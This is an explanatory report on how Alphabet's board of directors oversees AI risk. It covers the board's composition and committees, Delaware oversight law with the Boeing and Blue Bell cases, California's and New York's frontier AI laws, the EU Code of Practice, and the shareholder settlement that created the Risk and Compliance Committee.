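# How Alphabet's board of directors oversees AI risk

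## Alphabet's board and what it means to oversee AI risk

Alphabet Inc. is the American company that owns Google and Google DeepMind, the laboratory that builds the Gemini AI models. Its board of directors has ten members, whom shareholders elect every year to oversee the executives who run the company. The leading Gemini models are frontier models, meaning they are among the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time. The board's work therefore includes overseeing AI risk, the harm that AI systems may do to users, the public or the company. Such harm ranges from defamation suits and privacy breaches to large-scale misuse or a loss of human control over a system.

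Board oversight means that directors set direction, receive reports, question management and intervene where necessary. Management runs the company, which includes training and testing models and choosing release dates.

### Alphabet, Google and Google DeepMind

Alphabet is a Delaware corporation whose shares trade on the Nasdaq. In its *Form 10-K* for 2025, the annual report it files with the US Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), Alphabet describes itself as "a collection of businesses", of which Google is the largest. It reports Google's results in two segments. Google Services includes Search, YouTube, Android and most of the advertising business, while Google Cloud sells computing and AI tools to other organisations. Alphabet reports its remaining businesses, including the driverless-taxi company Waymo, as Other Bets.

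Google DeepMind doesn't fit neatly under any of these headings. Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded DeepMind in 2010 and Google bought it in 2014, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*. In 2023 Google combined it with the Brain team from Google Research to form Google DeepMind. Alphabet reports the cost of developing its general AI models under "Alphabet-level activities" rather than in either Google segment. That line also covers philanthropy, shared legal costs and certain fines, according to Alphabet's *FAQs and General Information*. This accounting is consistent with Alphabet's description of frontier models as something it develops centrally to serve all its businesses, but it doesn't establish who oversees the work.

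On 5 August 2026, Hassabis gave up day-to-day control of Google DeepMind to become its chair and Alphabet's chief scientist, as he and Sundar Pichai told staff in *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (2026). Koray Kavukcuoglu, previously the laboratory's chief technology officer, now runs it as senior vice president. He leads Gemini development and reports to Pichai, the chief executive of both Alphabet and Google, who sits on Alphabet's board. Pichai is therefore the only person between Kavukcuoglu and the other directors. The announcement did not give Hassabis a seat on the board.

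*How stalled models, missed deadlines, and staff burnout led to the unraveling* (Nolan, 2026) reports that engineers at Google DeepMind said the parent company was gradually absorbing the laboratory, but a Google spokesperson said it would retain separate leadership and research autonomy. Either way, the laboratory answers to Pichai, who answers to the board. But the directors could hear less about the laboratory's concerns if a loss of independence makes it harder for its staff to press objections that commercial managers do not share.

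### What a board does that management does not

Under Alphabet's *Corporate Governance Guidelines*, which the board last revised on 28 January 2026, directors evaluate the company's overall strategy, oversee management's performance, choose the chair and the chief executive, and oversee risk. They may question any manager or employee as their duties require. They may also hire outside experts at Alphabet's expense without asking management, so they could, for instance, commission their own review of a model's safety tests. The guidelines are not legally binding, and the board's enforceable duties come chiefly from Delaware law.

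The board's strongest power is its control over who runs the company. It appoints the executive officers, who serve at its discretion, according to Alphabet's *Notice of 2026 Annual Meeting of Shareholders and Proxy Statement* (2026). (A proxy statement is the document a company sends to shareholders before its annual meeting, describing the directors, the committees and the matters up for a vote.) The board's main weakness is that it has limited time. The full board met eight times in 2025, and between meetings the directors depend on management for most of what they learn.

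The guidelines also tie oversight to the interests of "Alphabet and its stockholders", and the risks they list are mostly to the company's finances, operations and reputation. Harm to the public fits most readily when it could also cost Alphabet money or damage its reputation. In the proxy statement, Alphabet goes somewhat further and accepts that the board is responsible for overseeing the human rights risks of AI. Still, a danger such as catastrophic misuse can be grave for the public long before it is material to a company of Alphabet's size.

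Two directors take part in the work they oversee. Pichai runs the company and sits on the board that judges how well it is run. Sergey Brin, a co-founder with no executive post, came out of retirement to help with the AI work, and one engineer described him to Nolan as "incredibly hands-on". The board therefore probably has a member who knows the models well. But a director who helps build a product is badly placed to check it, and the other directors learn what Brin sees at the office only if somebody tells them.

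### The directors and committees in 2026

The ten directors below stood for re-election at the annual meeting of 5 June 2026. Seven are independent under Nasdaq's rules, meaning they have no employment or other disqualifying tie to the company.

| Director | Position | Since | Independent | Standing committees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| John Hennessy | Chair of the board; former president of Stanford University | 2004 | Yes | Governance (chair) |
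| Larry Page | Co-founder | 1998 | No | Executive (chair) |
| Sergey Brin | Co-founder | 1998 | No | Executive |
| Sundar Pichai | Chief executive of Alphabet and Google | 2017 | No | Executive |
| Frances Arnold | Professor at the California Institute of Technology | 2019 | Yes | Governance |
| Marty Chávez | Partner at the asset manager Sixth Street | 2022 | Yes | Audit; Risk |
| John Doerr | Chair of the venture capital firm Kleiner Perkins | 1999 | Yes | Compensation |
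| Roger Ferguson | Chief investment officer of Red Cell Partners | 2016 | Yes | Audit (chair); Risk (chair) |
| Ram Shriram | Managing partner of Sherpalo Ventures | 1998 | Yes | Compensation |
| Robin Washington | President, chief operating and financial officer of Salesforce | 2019 | Yes | Compensation (chair); Audit; Risk |

Hennessy has chaired the board since January 2018. The chair develops the board's agendas, and so has a large say in whether the directors discuss a troubling AI test result.

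The Audit Committee is the busiest of the five standing committees. It oversees financial, operational and infrastructure risk, and it met thirteen times in 2025. In October 2025 the board created the Risk and Compliance Committee (the Risk Committee) to oversee legal, policy, reputational and operational risk, and it met once before the year ended. Both committees have the same three members, with Ferguson as chair, so the change added a second agenda but no new people. Washington has an especially heavy load, serving on three committees and chairing one of them while working as a senior executive at another large company.

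The Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee (the Compensation Committee) met five times in 2025. The Nominating and Corporate Governance Committee, which evaluates candidates for the board, met four times. Only independent directors sit on these four committees, though any director may attend their meetings. The Executive Committee consists of Page, Brin and Pichai, and did not meet in 2025.

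Directors can qualify as independent under the Nasdaq tests and still have close ties to the company. Doerr and Shriram joined the board in the 1990s, when Google was a start-up. Funds affiliated with Doerr's firm also invest alongside Alphabet, which discloses that they put about $120 million into a recent funding round for Waymo. Alphabet adds that Doerr has no material interest in that deal, and nothing in the disclosure suggests a breach of the rules. The seven independent directors have no disqualifying ties, but the Nasdaq tests don't measure how readily any of them would oppose the founders.

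Larry Page and Sergey Brin hold 27.4% and 25.3% of the votes, almost entirely through Class B shares, which carry ten votes each. Together they have a majority, so nobody can replace a director or pass a shareholder proposal if both oppose it.

The table is current as of 6 April 2026. In July, the web page for Alphabet's *Leadership Development, Inclusion and Compensation Committee Charter* still listed the same three members, and the August reshuffle at Google DeepMind changed management but not the board. It is not certain whether any director has joined or left since June, so anyone relying on the list should check Alphabet's latest Form 8-K filings. US companies must use that form to report a director's departure or mid-year appointment, normally within four business days.

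### Three levels of involvement

"The board oversees AI" can describe very different amounts of work. Directors may set AI strategy, monitor risk, or approve or stop a particular decision. To see how much these roles differ, suppose Google DeepMind is developing a model that can operate a company's computer network for days without supervision.

- **Setting strategy.** A year before the planned release, the directors discuss a proposal to spend heavily on such models and to sell them to businesses before offering them to the public. They support it, and ask that the budget for safety testing grow at the same rate. Nobody in the room can yet know how dangerous the finished model will be.
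- **Monitoring risk.** A month before the release, managers report to the Risk Committee that the model is far better than its predecessor at breaking into protected networks. The members ask which safeguards will be ready and request the test results for their next meeting. Management still chooses the release date.
- **Approving or stopping a decision.** A week before the release, one of the safeguards fails. The chief executive wants to go ahead with a limited group of customers and puts the question to the board, which votes to hold the model back until it passes a second test.

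The directors themselves decide what happens to the model only in the last case. Public statements about oversight often don't specify the level of involvement, so readers can easily mistake a claim about strategy for a claim about safety decisions. Alphabet, for example, tells shareholders that AI strategy is "regularly and extensively covered at full Board meetings". If that is accurate, the directors are involved at the level of strategy, but it does not establish that they see the results of dangerous-capability tests, let alone vote on releases.

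A board can do its job well without approving every release, and would probably do it badly if it tried to approve them all. Nolan reported that in the summer of 2026 Google released three of its smaller Flash models while the larger Gemini 3.5 Pro was still in testing. Part-time directors who meet eight times a year would add little to each of those decisions, and managers could later point to the board's approval to avoid blame.

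The case for reserving a few decisions for the directors is stronger. Some releases are irreversible. Users have downloaded Google's open Gemma models more than 900 million times, according to figures published by Pichai and Hassabis, and the directors cannot recall those copies by a later vote. The executives who decide on a release are also held responsible for falling behind competitors, which gives them a reason to discount warnings. It is therefore useful to look for a rule, set in advance, that sends certain decisions to the board, such as whether to release a model that has crossed a stated danger threshold.

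### The questions to ask, in order

A person judging the board from outside can take five questions in turn.

1. **What must the board do?** Law, exchange rules and the company's own public commitments set the minimum. Without that minimum, a critic has only personal preference to measure the directors against.
2. **Who has the job?** AI risk may belong to the full board, to a named committee, or to several bodies that each assume another is watching.
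3. **What do those directors hear?** It matters how often reports arrive, who writes them, and whether bad news can reach the directors without first passing through the people who want to ship the model. Alphabet mentions an annual company-wide risk assessment, but a year is a long interval in AI development.
4. **What do they know about AI?** Directors need enough knowledge to see what a report leaves out. This comes after the question about reports because even Hennessy, a computer scientist with a Turing Award, cannot interrogate a test result that nobody has sent.
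5. **What do they decide?** The test is whether the directors have changed, delayed or stopped anything, or have at least arranged for the hardest decisions to come to them.

A poor answer early in the list usually weakens everything after it, but not always. For example, if records showed that the directors had once held back a dangerous model, it would matter much less that no charter mentioned AI.

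### What each kind of evidence can prove

The evidence is best for the early questions and worst for the last, which is what the board has actually done. The strongest evidence of that would be the minutes of board meetings and the papers managers sent to directors. Neither is public, and under its guidelines Alphabet expects directors to keep their deliberations confidential. Such records mostly come to light when shareholders sue or use their right under Delaware law to inspect a company's books.

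Specific facts in SEC filings come next. A reader can rely on details such as who sits on a committee or how often it met, because a company risks legal liability if it misstates them. But these details prove little else. A reader can be certain that the Risk Committee met once in 2025, but can't tell from that whether anyone raised AI.

General assurances in the same filings deserve less weight. In the letter to shareholders that opens the proxy statement, Hennessy wrote that the board is "actively engaged with management" in overseeing responsible AI development. This shows what the company is prepared to tell investors. The proxy statement's fullest account of AI oversight is in an argument against a shareholder proposal, where Alphabet had an incentive to present its arrangements favourably.

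A committee charter, which sets out the duties and powers the board gives a committee, is the best evidence of what the committee is assigned to do but almost no evidence of how well it does it. Governance documents can also be out of date. Alphabet's January 2026 guidelines list four standing committees and omit the Risk Committee, which had existed for three months. The April 2026 proxy statement corrects this omission.

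Press reports can cover matters that filings do not, but their sources seldom attend board meetings. Nolan spoke to three current employees and one former employee about the delays to Gemini 3.5 Pro, which missed release dates in June and July 2026. The engineers blamed the delays on the company's failure to prioritize coding abilities. Nobody outside the company can tell from that account whether the directors discussed the delay, pressed for a faster release or had no part in it.

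## What the law and public commitments require of the board

Alphabet's directors owe the company a duty of oversight under Delaware law, which requires them to make a good-faith effort to set up a reporting system and respond to warning signs. The duty covers compliance with AI laws, but it may not cover a dangerous model that the company can legally release. Newer laws and public commitments are more specific, but only a few of their requirements apply to the board rather than to the company as a whole.

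Alphabet is still incorporated in Delaware, but other large companies have left, including Tesla, which moved to Texas in 2024. Alphabet could leave too if its board proposed the move and Page and Brin agreed. Another state's law would then govern most of what follows.

### How the Delaware courts built the duty

The duty takes its name from a 1996 decision of the Court of Chancery, Delaware's specialist business court. Caremark International, a healthcare company, had paid about $250 million to resolve charges over payments to doctors who referred patients to it. Shareholders sued the directors on the company's behalf, in what is called a derivative suit, arguing that they should have prevented the misconduct. Chancellor William Allen wrote that directors must try in good faith to ensure that the company's reporting system will bring them the information they need in time. But he would hold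 them liable only for "a sustained or systematic failure of the board to exercise oversight".

The Delaware Supreme Court adopted this reasoning in *Stone v. Ritter* in 2006. It held that directors breach the duty if they fail entirely to set up any system of reporting or controls, or if they set one up but consciously fail to monitor it, so that they never learn of problems that need their attention. In either case a shareholder must show bad faith, meaning that the directors knew they were not doing their job. The directors in *Stone* won. Their bank had paid $50 million over its employees' failure to follow anti-money-laundering law, but the board had put a compliance programme in place and received periodic reports on it.

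The court also classed the duty of oversight as part of the duty of loyalty. Delaware lets companies excuse their directors from paying damages for carelessness, but not for disloyalty. Directors who breach the duty of oversight may therefore have to pay damages themselves, although shareholders rarely prove a breach.

For years judges dismissed most of these claims at an early stage. But in *Marchand v. Barnhill*, Chief Justice Strine (2019) of the Delaware Supreme Court allowed a suit to proceed against the directors of Blue Bell Creameries, an ice cream maker whose products had caused a listeria outbreak that killed three people. Managers knew of five positive listeria tests in 2013 and ten in 2014, but the board's minutes did not mention them. The 2014 minutes referred to sanitation only once, when an executive remarked that an outside audit had gone well.

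The directors replied that Blue Bell had followed food safety regulations, given its staff safety manuals and commissioned audits, and that managers regularly discussed operations with the board. Strine rejected both arguments. He reasoned that management's compliance with routine regulations didn't show that the board itself was monitoring food safety, and that managers touch on operations at almost every board meeting of every company. Because food safety was "essential and mission critical" for Blue Bell, the board had to make its own effort to monitor it.

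The opinion did not set a high standard. Its "bottom-line requirement" is that directors try to put a reasonable system in place, and the court expressly declined to examine how well such a system worked. Strine noted that claims usually fail when the company can point to a relevant committee, a regular protocol for reports or outside monitors. General Motors shareholders, who argued that the company should have had a better system for reporting risk to its board, lost on that ground in 2015, even though GM's failures had injured and killed customers.

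### What was missing at Boeing

*In re The Boeing Company Derivative Litigation* (Zurn, 2021) applied *Marchand* to aircraft safety. Crashes of Boeing 737 MAX planes in October 2018 and March 2019 had killed 346 people. Zurn, a judge of the Court of Chancery, was deciding whether to dismiss the shareholders' suit, so she accepted their detailed allegations as true, and no trial tested them.

Boeing's board approved development of the 737 MAX in August 2011. Three people who were present recalled that no director asked how larger engines would affect safety. The board then let the chief executive decide the final specifications without further approval. The new engines tended to push the plane's nose up in flight, so Boeing added software called MCAS that pushed it down. MCAS relied on a single sensor that was prone to failure. Boeing's own analysts concluded that a malfunction could be catastrophic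 if a pilot took more than ten seconds to respond, but nobody told the board.

Boeing had board committees and risk reports, but Zurn found that they did not deal with airplane safety. None of the five committees had responsibility for safety in its charter. The Audit Committee oversaw risk in general and never discussed the safety of the 737 MAX between the start of its development and its grounding. The directors received a company-wide risk review each year, but it focused on production and finance. Engineers could report concerns to an internal safety review board, which had no link to the directors.

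A week after the first crash, the chief executive wrote to the directors for the first time about it and told them the fleet was safe. Attendance at the board's first call about the crash was optional. At its December meeting, the board set aside five minutes for a legal memo that covered the crash among other matters. In February 2019, less than a month before the second crash, it postponed any investigation of its own.

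Zurn allowed the claim under both parts of the Caremark test. The directors had set up no system for monitoring airplane safety, and they had ignored the first crash, which they knew about from the press. She also found evidence that they knew their oversight was inadequate. After the second crash, one director proposed giving a whole meeting to quality and recalled that another company's board had begun every meeting with product safety. The lead director falsely told newspapers that the board had met very quickly after the first crash and had considered grounding the planes then.

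The parties settled before trial, and the court approved the deal on 23 February 2022. *Chancery OKs Record $237.5M Boeing 737 Max Damage Deal* (Montgomery, 2022) reports that the crashes had cost Boeing roughly $22.5 billion. The directors' insurers paid the company $237.5 million, about 1% of that. Boeing also agreed to add a director with experience in aviation, engineering or product safety, and to require its chief safety officer to report to a board committee. An ombudsperson would take employees' safety concerns for five years, according to Lieff Cabraser, a law firm that represented the shareholders. Since insurers paid, the threat of personal liability probably deterred the directors less than the damage to their reputations.

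Zurn dismissed the claims against Boeing's officers on procedural grounds, without deciding whether officers owe a duty of oversight. In a 2023 case about McDonald's, the Court of Chancery held that officers owe this duty within their areas of responsibility. Pichai could therefore face an oversight claim both as a director and as chief executive.

### A checklist for a safety-critical product

The failings at Boeing suggest eight questions to ask about any company whose product could kill people or cause damage on a similar scale. The court did not intend its findings as a list of requirements, and directors have wide discretion to design their own arrangements, so one "no" answer is a reason to look further but does not by itself show a breach.

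1. Does a committee charter mention the safety of the product? General responsibility for risk was not enough at Boeing.
2. Does the board discuss safety on a fixed schedule, at least once or twice a year?
3. Must management report on safety, including bad news? If the chief executive chooses what to send and when, the directors have no way of noticing an omission.
4. Do directors hear from the people who run safety? The heads of engineering and safety for Boeing's commercial aircraft first presented to the board a month after the second crash.
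5. Can an employee's safety complaint reach the board if middle managers reject it?
6. Does a serious accident or alarming test result go to the directors immediately, under a rule set in advance?
7. Do directors consider safety when they approve a product, and do major design changes come back to them?
8. Do the minutes show directors questioning management and seeking facts from other sources?

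The first question can be answered from published charters. The others depend mostly on internal records, although companies sometimes describe their practices in filings. The Boeing case is also a warning about annual risk reviews like Alphabet's. The court gave Boeing's annual review little weight because the review did not address the danger at issue.

### Whether the duty reaches AI risk

Directors may not knowingly let the company break the law, even if doing so would be profitable. But they may take large commercial risks, and judges are reluctant to hold them liable for the losses. In 2009, for example, the Court of Chancery dismissed a claim against the directors of Citigroup, which had lost billions of dollars on subprime mortgages.

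The closest precedent for AI is probably the litigation over SolarWinds, a software company. Hackers hid malicious code in one of its products and used it to break into customers' networks, including those of US government agencies. The board had assigned cybersecurity to committees, but they did not report to the full board on it for more than two years before the attack came to light. The Court of Chancery nevertheless dismissed the shareholders' claim in 2022, and the Delaware Supreme Court affirmed the next year. A main reason for the dismissal was that the shareholders had not shown that the company broke any law. The Chancery judge did not rule out that failing to oversee a business risk could amount to bad faith in an extreme case.

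Suppose Google released a model that could guide an amateur through an attack on a power grid. Its managers knew this from testing but did not tell the board, and no law prohibited the release. If criminals used the model for such an attack, the public would suffer most of the harm, and Alphabet might lose billions of dollars in sales and legal claims. Alphabet's directors would have a strong argument that, as at SolarWinds, this was a business risk made worse by other people's crimes.

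Shareholders would also have arguments. Strine described the duty as covering a company's "operational viability" and financial performance as well as its legal compliance, and food safety mattered so much in *Marchand* because customers could die. But Blue Bell and Boeing both worked under detailed safety regulation, and Zurn expressly noted that airplane safety was externally regulated as well as mission critical. Neither case establishes that directors must monitor a danger the law does not address.

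New AI laws could narrow this gap by turning safety promises into legal obligations. The clearest example is California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53), which took effect on 1 January 2026 and requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks and to follow it. If Google commits in that framework to test models for dangerous capabilities and then skips a test to meet a release date, it now breaks California law, whereas before 2026 it would have broken only a voluntary promise. A board with no way to learn of such violations would be closer to the position of Blue Bell's directors.

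There are several objections to relying on this route:

- SB 53 is mainly a transparency law. A developer can comply by publishing a weak framework and following it, however dangerous its models are, and the directors would then be overseeing compliance with a weak promise.
- The penalties are small for Alphabet. California can seek up to $1 million per violation from a company with annual revenue of more than $400 billion. The European Union's AI Act is a more serious threat, because it allows fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover for developers of general-purpose models.
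- AI safety may not be "mission critical" to so varied a business. Blue Bell made little besides ice cream, and commercial aircraft brought in about 62% of Boeing's revenue in 2017, whereas most of Alphabet's revenue comes from advertising. This objection is weakening as Alphabet builds the same Gemini models into Search and its other main products.
- Directors could satisfy the duty with a mediocre system. If a committee receives regular reports on AI safety, a court will probably not ask whether the reports are any good.

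The last objection seems to me the strongest, since new legislation does nothing to remove it.

It also limits what a lawsuit can achieve. The duty can lead a board to set up a channel for bad news, but it gives the directors little guidance on how to respond to that news.

### Which board records shareholders may inspect

Shareholders need internal records to bring these claims, because a court will not infer bad faith from a disaster alone. Section 220 of Delaware's corporation law lets them inspect some of a company's books before suing. K&L Gates' *Approval of US$237.5 Million Settlement in Boeing Derivative Action* (2022) attributes much of the Boeing case's importance to this right. Boeing's shareholders obtained more than 44,100 documents, totalling over 630,000 pages. Zurn considered it reasonable to infer that any evidence in the directors' favour would have been in those documents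 if it existed.

Delaware narrowed the right in March 2025. A shareholder must still have a proper purpose, such as investigating suspected wrongdoing, and must now describe that purpose and the records sought "with reasonable particularity". The records must also relate specifically to the purpose. The law now limits inspection mainly to a list of formal documents, and those most useful for judging oversight are:

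- minutes of meetings of the board and its committees, and records of any action they took
- materials that directors received in connection with those actions
- questionnaires about the independence of directors and officers.

The list does not include emails. If a company has no minutes, a court may order it to produce their functional equivalent. A court may also order the company to release other specific records, but only if the shareholder shows a compelling need and proves by clear and convincing evidence that the records are necessary and essential.

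The change would affect the two parts of the Caremark test differently. The decision in *Marchand* rested largely on what the board's minutes left out, and shareholders can still obtain minutes. It would be harder to show what directors knew. In the Boeing case, some of that evidence was in emails, including a director's proposal for a meeting on quality and many of the chief executive's reassurances to the board. If Alphabet's Risk Committee heard a presentation on a model's dangerous capabilities and took no action, the company could also argue that shareholders were not entitled to the slides because they were not provided "in connection with" an action.

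An inspection may not inform the public either, because the company can place reasonable restrictions on the confidentiality and use of the records. Companies also know that shareholders may read their minutes. The law firm Weil Gotshal (2021) concluded from the Boeing decision that boards should document their safety oversight in a form they can produce to shareholders. Following that advice may improve oversight, but it may also lead boards to write minutes with a future judge in mind.

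### What newer rules and commitments ask of the board

Four newer instruments, two state laws and two voluntary ones, deal specifically with advanced AI. They differ widely in how much they require of directors.

| Instrument | Main demands on the company | Demands on the board |
|---|---|---|
| EU General-Purpose AI Code of Practice | Assess and reduce systemic risks; report to the EU's AI Office | Oversee systemic risk through a committee, unless another suitable independent body does so; oversee resources for managing it |
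| California's SB 53 | Publish and follow a safety framework; report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days | Receive employees' safety disclosures at least quarterly |
| New York's RAISE Act | Publish and follow a safety framework; report safety incidents within 72 hours | Nothing specific |
| White House Accord on Super Intelligence | Set up safety controls, an internal team to check them and an external audit | Have an independent committee receive reports and ensure that problems are fixed |

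**The EU Code.** The European Commission published the Code in July 2025 to help developers show that they comply with the AI Act. Signing is voluntary, and Google signed while Meta refused. The Act itself is binding, and under its timetable the Commission could start enforcing the rules for general-purpose models on 2 August 2026.

The Code's safety chapter covers systemic risks, such as help with biological weapons or loss of control over a model. Measure 8.1 requires signatories to define who is responsible for these risks at every level of the organisation. A large company can normally meet the oversight requirement by giving the job to a board committee, such as a risk or audit committee, or to "suitable independent bodies", such as councils. Google could therefore comply without giving the job to a committee of Alphabet directors. The executive who monitors the risks should not also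 run the research or products that create them. Neither this measure nor the one on resources requires directors to approve a model's release.

Only one provision of California's SB 53 mentions directors. It requires large developers to give employees who work on catastrophic risk an anonymous way to report dangers and violations. The company must share those reports and its responses with its officers and directors at least once a quarter, leaving out any officer or director accused of wrongdoing in a report. Boeing lacked a channel like this. But the channel covers only what employees choose to report, so directors could receive nothing for a year either because staff had no concerns or because they did not trust the system.

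It is also uncertain which directors must receive the reports. The law refers to the directors of the developer. If the developer is Google, a subsidiary of Alphabet, the company might argue that the reports need not go to Alphabet's ten directors. Sending them to Alphabet's board anyway would be safer and would better serve the law's purpose.

Governor Kathy Hochul signed New York's RAISE Act in December 2025, and, as later amended, it takes effect on 1 January 2027. It resembles SB 53 but has no equivalent of the quarterly reports to directors. It still affects the board indirectly, because the directors must oversee Alphabet's compliance with it. In December 2025, President Trump issued an executive order directing the Justice Department to challenge state AI laws in court, but an executive order cannot repeal a state statute.

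Pichai signed the White House Accord for Google on 29 September 2026, alongside leaders of five other companies. According to *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026), the Accord describes four layers of control. The company monitors its models' capabilities and alignment during training and deployment, an internal team checks that the controls work, and an external auditor or evaluator assesses them. The fourth layer is an independent board committee, which receives reports from all of these groups and makes sure the company fixes the problems they find.

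The Accord is the most demanding of the four instruments for directors, because it gives them a source of information outside management. It also has the least legal force. Trump called it morally binding, but it creates no new regulatory requirements. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, summarized part of its message to the companies as "police yourselves".

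The Accord originally had no dates. In early December the six companies agreed to the following deadlines, which Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, took from a White House statement:

- By 31 December 2026, each company will form an internal team to monitor model safety, hire an external auditor and announce a timetable for technical safety controls.
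- By 31 January 2027, each company will have minimum internal standards for those controls, and will "aim to" hold a meeting of an independent board committee to review compliance.

The wording on the board meeting is looser than the rest, and the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. The committee that meets in January may therefore have a plan to review but no findings.

The auditors' reports could matter more later. Breaching the Accord is not illegal, so a breach would not in itself support a claim under the duty of oversight. But if an auditor told a committee that Google was violating SB 53 or its own published framework, the directors would have received the kind of warning that they must not ignore under the second part of the Caremark test.

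## Which committees are responsible for AI risk

No committee of Alphabet's board has AI risk in its charter. Alphabet assigns the strategic, execution and human rights risks of AI to the full board. The Risk Committee's general categories cover some of AI's other risks. The boundary between the board's responsibilities and the committee's is unclear, so the documents don't show who would have to act on a dangerous test result.

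### The charters before and after October 2025

A committee's charter lists the risks the board has assigned to it, and the wording shows how firm each duty is. Under its charter, for example, Alphabet's Risk and Compliance Committee must review the effectiveness of the company's code of conduct "at least annually". Shareholders who obtained the minutes could check whether it had done so. But the committee receives reports from management "as necessary or appropriate", which leaves the timing to the committee and, in practice, to the managers who know what there is to report. The date at the foot of the charter also matters, because a company can replace the text on its website without announcing it.

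In 2020 the committee responsible for most risks was called the Audit Committee. A shareholder proposal from that time, ICCR's *Human Rights Risk Committee of the Board*, noted that the committee oversaw operational infrastructure, including data privacy, but argued that Alphabet's oversight of human rights was inadequate. Within about a year the board had renamed the committee the Audit and Compliance Committee and added competition, civil and human rights, and sustainability to its charter (Alphabet, 2021).

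The Investor Alliance for Human Rights quoted the resulting list of risks in *Establish a Risk Oversight Committee*, and AI was not on it. In *AI Principles and Board Oversight* (2024), the Alliance accepted that the charter covered data privacy and human rights but asked the board to add AI. Although the charter did not name AI, Alphabet (2024) said the committee was already dealing with it, and that regular reports from the committee and management kept the board "deeply involved" in overseeing AI strategy.

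On 22 October 2025, the board divided the old committee's work between the Risk Committee's new charter and Alphabet's *Audit Committee Charter*. Neither charter mentions AI. The table shows what happened to each risk on the old list.

| Risk in the old charter | Position since 22 October 2025 |
|---|---|
| Financial | Audit Committee |
| Operational | Both: the Audit Committee has operations and infrastructure, and the Risk Committee has "operational risks" |
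| Legal, regulatory and compliance | Risk Committee |
| Reputational | Risk Committee |
| Competition | Not named, but part of the Risk Committee's work on legal compliance |
| Data privacy and security | In neither charter; Alphabet's proxy statement gives it to the full board |
| Civil and human rights | In neither charter; the proxy statement gives the human rights risks of AI to the full board |
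| Sustainability | In neither charter |

Human rights were in the charter for about five years. Their removal matters for AI because many harms from AI, such as surveillance or a biased hiring tool, fitted most easily under privacy or human rights. The Risk Committee can still consider these harms as reputational risks, or as "social or political issues significant to the Company's operations", another phrase in its charter. But shareholders who want to know what the committee did about human rights in a given year would now first have to establish that the subject is part of its job, because the board no longer expressly tells it to oversee human rights.

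The full board has no charter of its own. Its responsibility for AI and human rights is based on a proxy statement that Alphabet rewrites every year, so the company could describe this responsibility differently next April without amending any governance document.

### The lawsuit that produced the Risk Committee

The board created the Risk Committee to settle an antitrust lawsuit, not because of AI risk. Two public pension funds, one for Detroit's police and firefighters and one for Bucks County employees, brought the suit on Alphabet's behalf in December 2021. They accused directors and executives of failing to oversee anticompetitive practices in Google's search, advertising technology and Android businesses, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Notice of Pendency and Proposed Settlement of Derivative Action*. The defendants denied the accusation,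 and the court made no findings on it.

Before suing, the funds had used their right to inspect company records and obtained papers that managers had sent to the board. Their law firm, Scott+Scott, argued in *Co-Lead Plaintiffs' Notice of Motion and Motion for Final Approval of Settlement* (2025) that product teams had made profitable decisions that carried serious legal risk, and that nobody had passed them to legal or compliance staff for review. It also argued that compliance had competed with accounting and financial controls for the board's attention, because one committee was responsible for all of them.

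AI came up in the motion mostly as a competition problem. The lawyers feared that Google would use its dominance in search to favour its own AI products, much as they alleged it had favoured its other products. At a hearing in July 2025, Alphabet's lawyer, Boris Feldman, said that in two years most of the compliance money in the settlement might go to "AI regulation in Europe". Nobody at the hearing raised dangerous capabilities or loss of control.

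In his April 2026 letter to shareholders, Hennessy presented the committee as a sign of the board's "commitment to robust oversight" and connected the new charters with issues raised by generative AI. He did not mention the lawsuit, although Feldman had told the judge that the committee was "a hundred percent this lawsuit" and that he did not believe the company would otherwise have agreed to it, according to the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Transcript of Proceedings* (2025).

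The dates support Feldman's account, although he had a reason to credit the lawsuit because he wanted the judge to approve the deal. Bloomberg Law's *Alphabet Investor Suit Ends After $500 Million Deal for Reforms* (2025) reported that Judge Rita Lin entered final judgment on 22 October 2025. The board adopted the two charters on the same day. It did not design the committee for AI, though it may well have come to see the committee as useful for that purpose.

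### What the settlement requires of the board

Scott+Scott's *Joint Stipulation and Agreement of Settlement* (2025) required the board to create the Risk Committee and transfer oversight of certain regulatory and compliance matters to it. The committee must receive periodic updates on the company's principal risks and compliance measures. It must also receive an update on the progress of the reforms within 18 months of the settlement's final approval. Lin gave that approval on 30 September 2025, according to Law360's *In re Alphabet, Inc., Shareholder Derivative Litigation*, so the update is due by the end of March 2027.

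These terms last for at least four years, until 30 September 2029 at the earliest. The board may change them sooner if it decides in good faith that they are against the company's interests. It must take advice from outside lawyers, record its reasons, keep the change narrow and give the shareholders' lawyers at least 30 days' notice. The court also keeps the power to enforce the settlement. Alphabet is therefore unlikely to abolish the committee quietly, though the settlement would not prevent it from doing so after 2029.

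The settlement also commits Alphabet to maintain two management bodies that support the committee:

- The Trust and Compliance Council includes several senior vice presidents who report directly to Pichai. It meets at least quarterly to discuss compliance at Google, including any area of risk that staff have rated high or critical.
- The Trust and Compliance Steering Committee consists of vice presidents from across the company. It meets at least six times a year and refers problems to the council.

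Managers outside these bodies may also report to the Risk Committee, though the settlement does not require them to. The option is useful for AI because a head of model safety could speak to the directors without going through a council that mainly deals with legal compliance.

Under the settlement, Alphabet must spend at least $500 million on compliance over a period of up to ten years. The money stays within the company, which decides how to divide it, and none of it is set aside for AI. The settlement also did not require the Risk Committee to have members with any particular expertise, or to have different members from the Audit Committee.

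### What the judge asked

Before granting preliminary approval, Lin (2025) put six questions to the parties in *Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing*. Several were about how much the settlement would change. She pointed out that Alphabet had promised to spend $500 million in total, not an additional $500 million, and asked how much it had planned to spend without the settlement.

Alphabet's lawyers wrote in *Defendants' Response to Order Requesting Supplemental Briefing* (2025) that the company could not say how much it already spent on compliance because it did not track that spending centrally. They also acknowledged that it had begun many of the other reforms before the settlement, leaving the board committee as the main part not yet in place. Lin said at the hearing that she found it hard to believe a company would promise such a sum with no idea of its current spending. She said that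 if her teenage son were already getting a $20 allowance, he would not put much value on a promise of at least $15.

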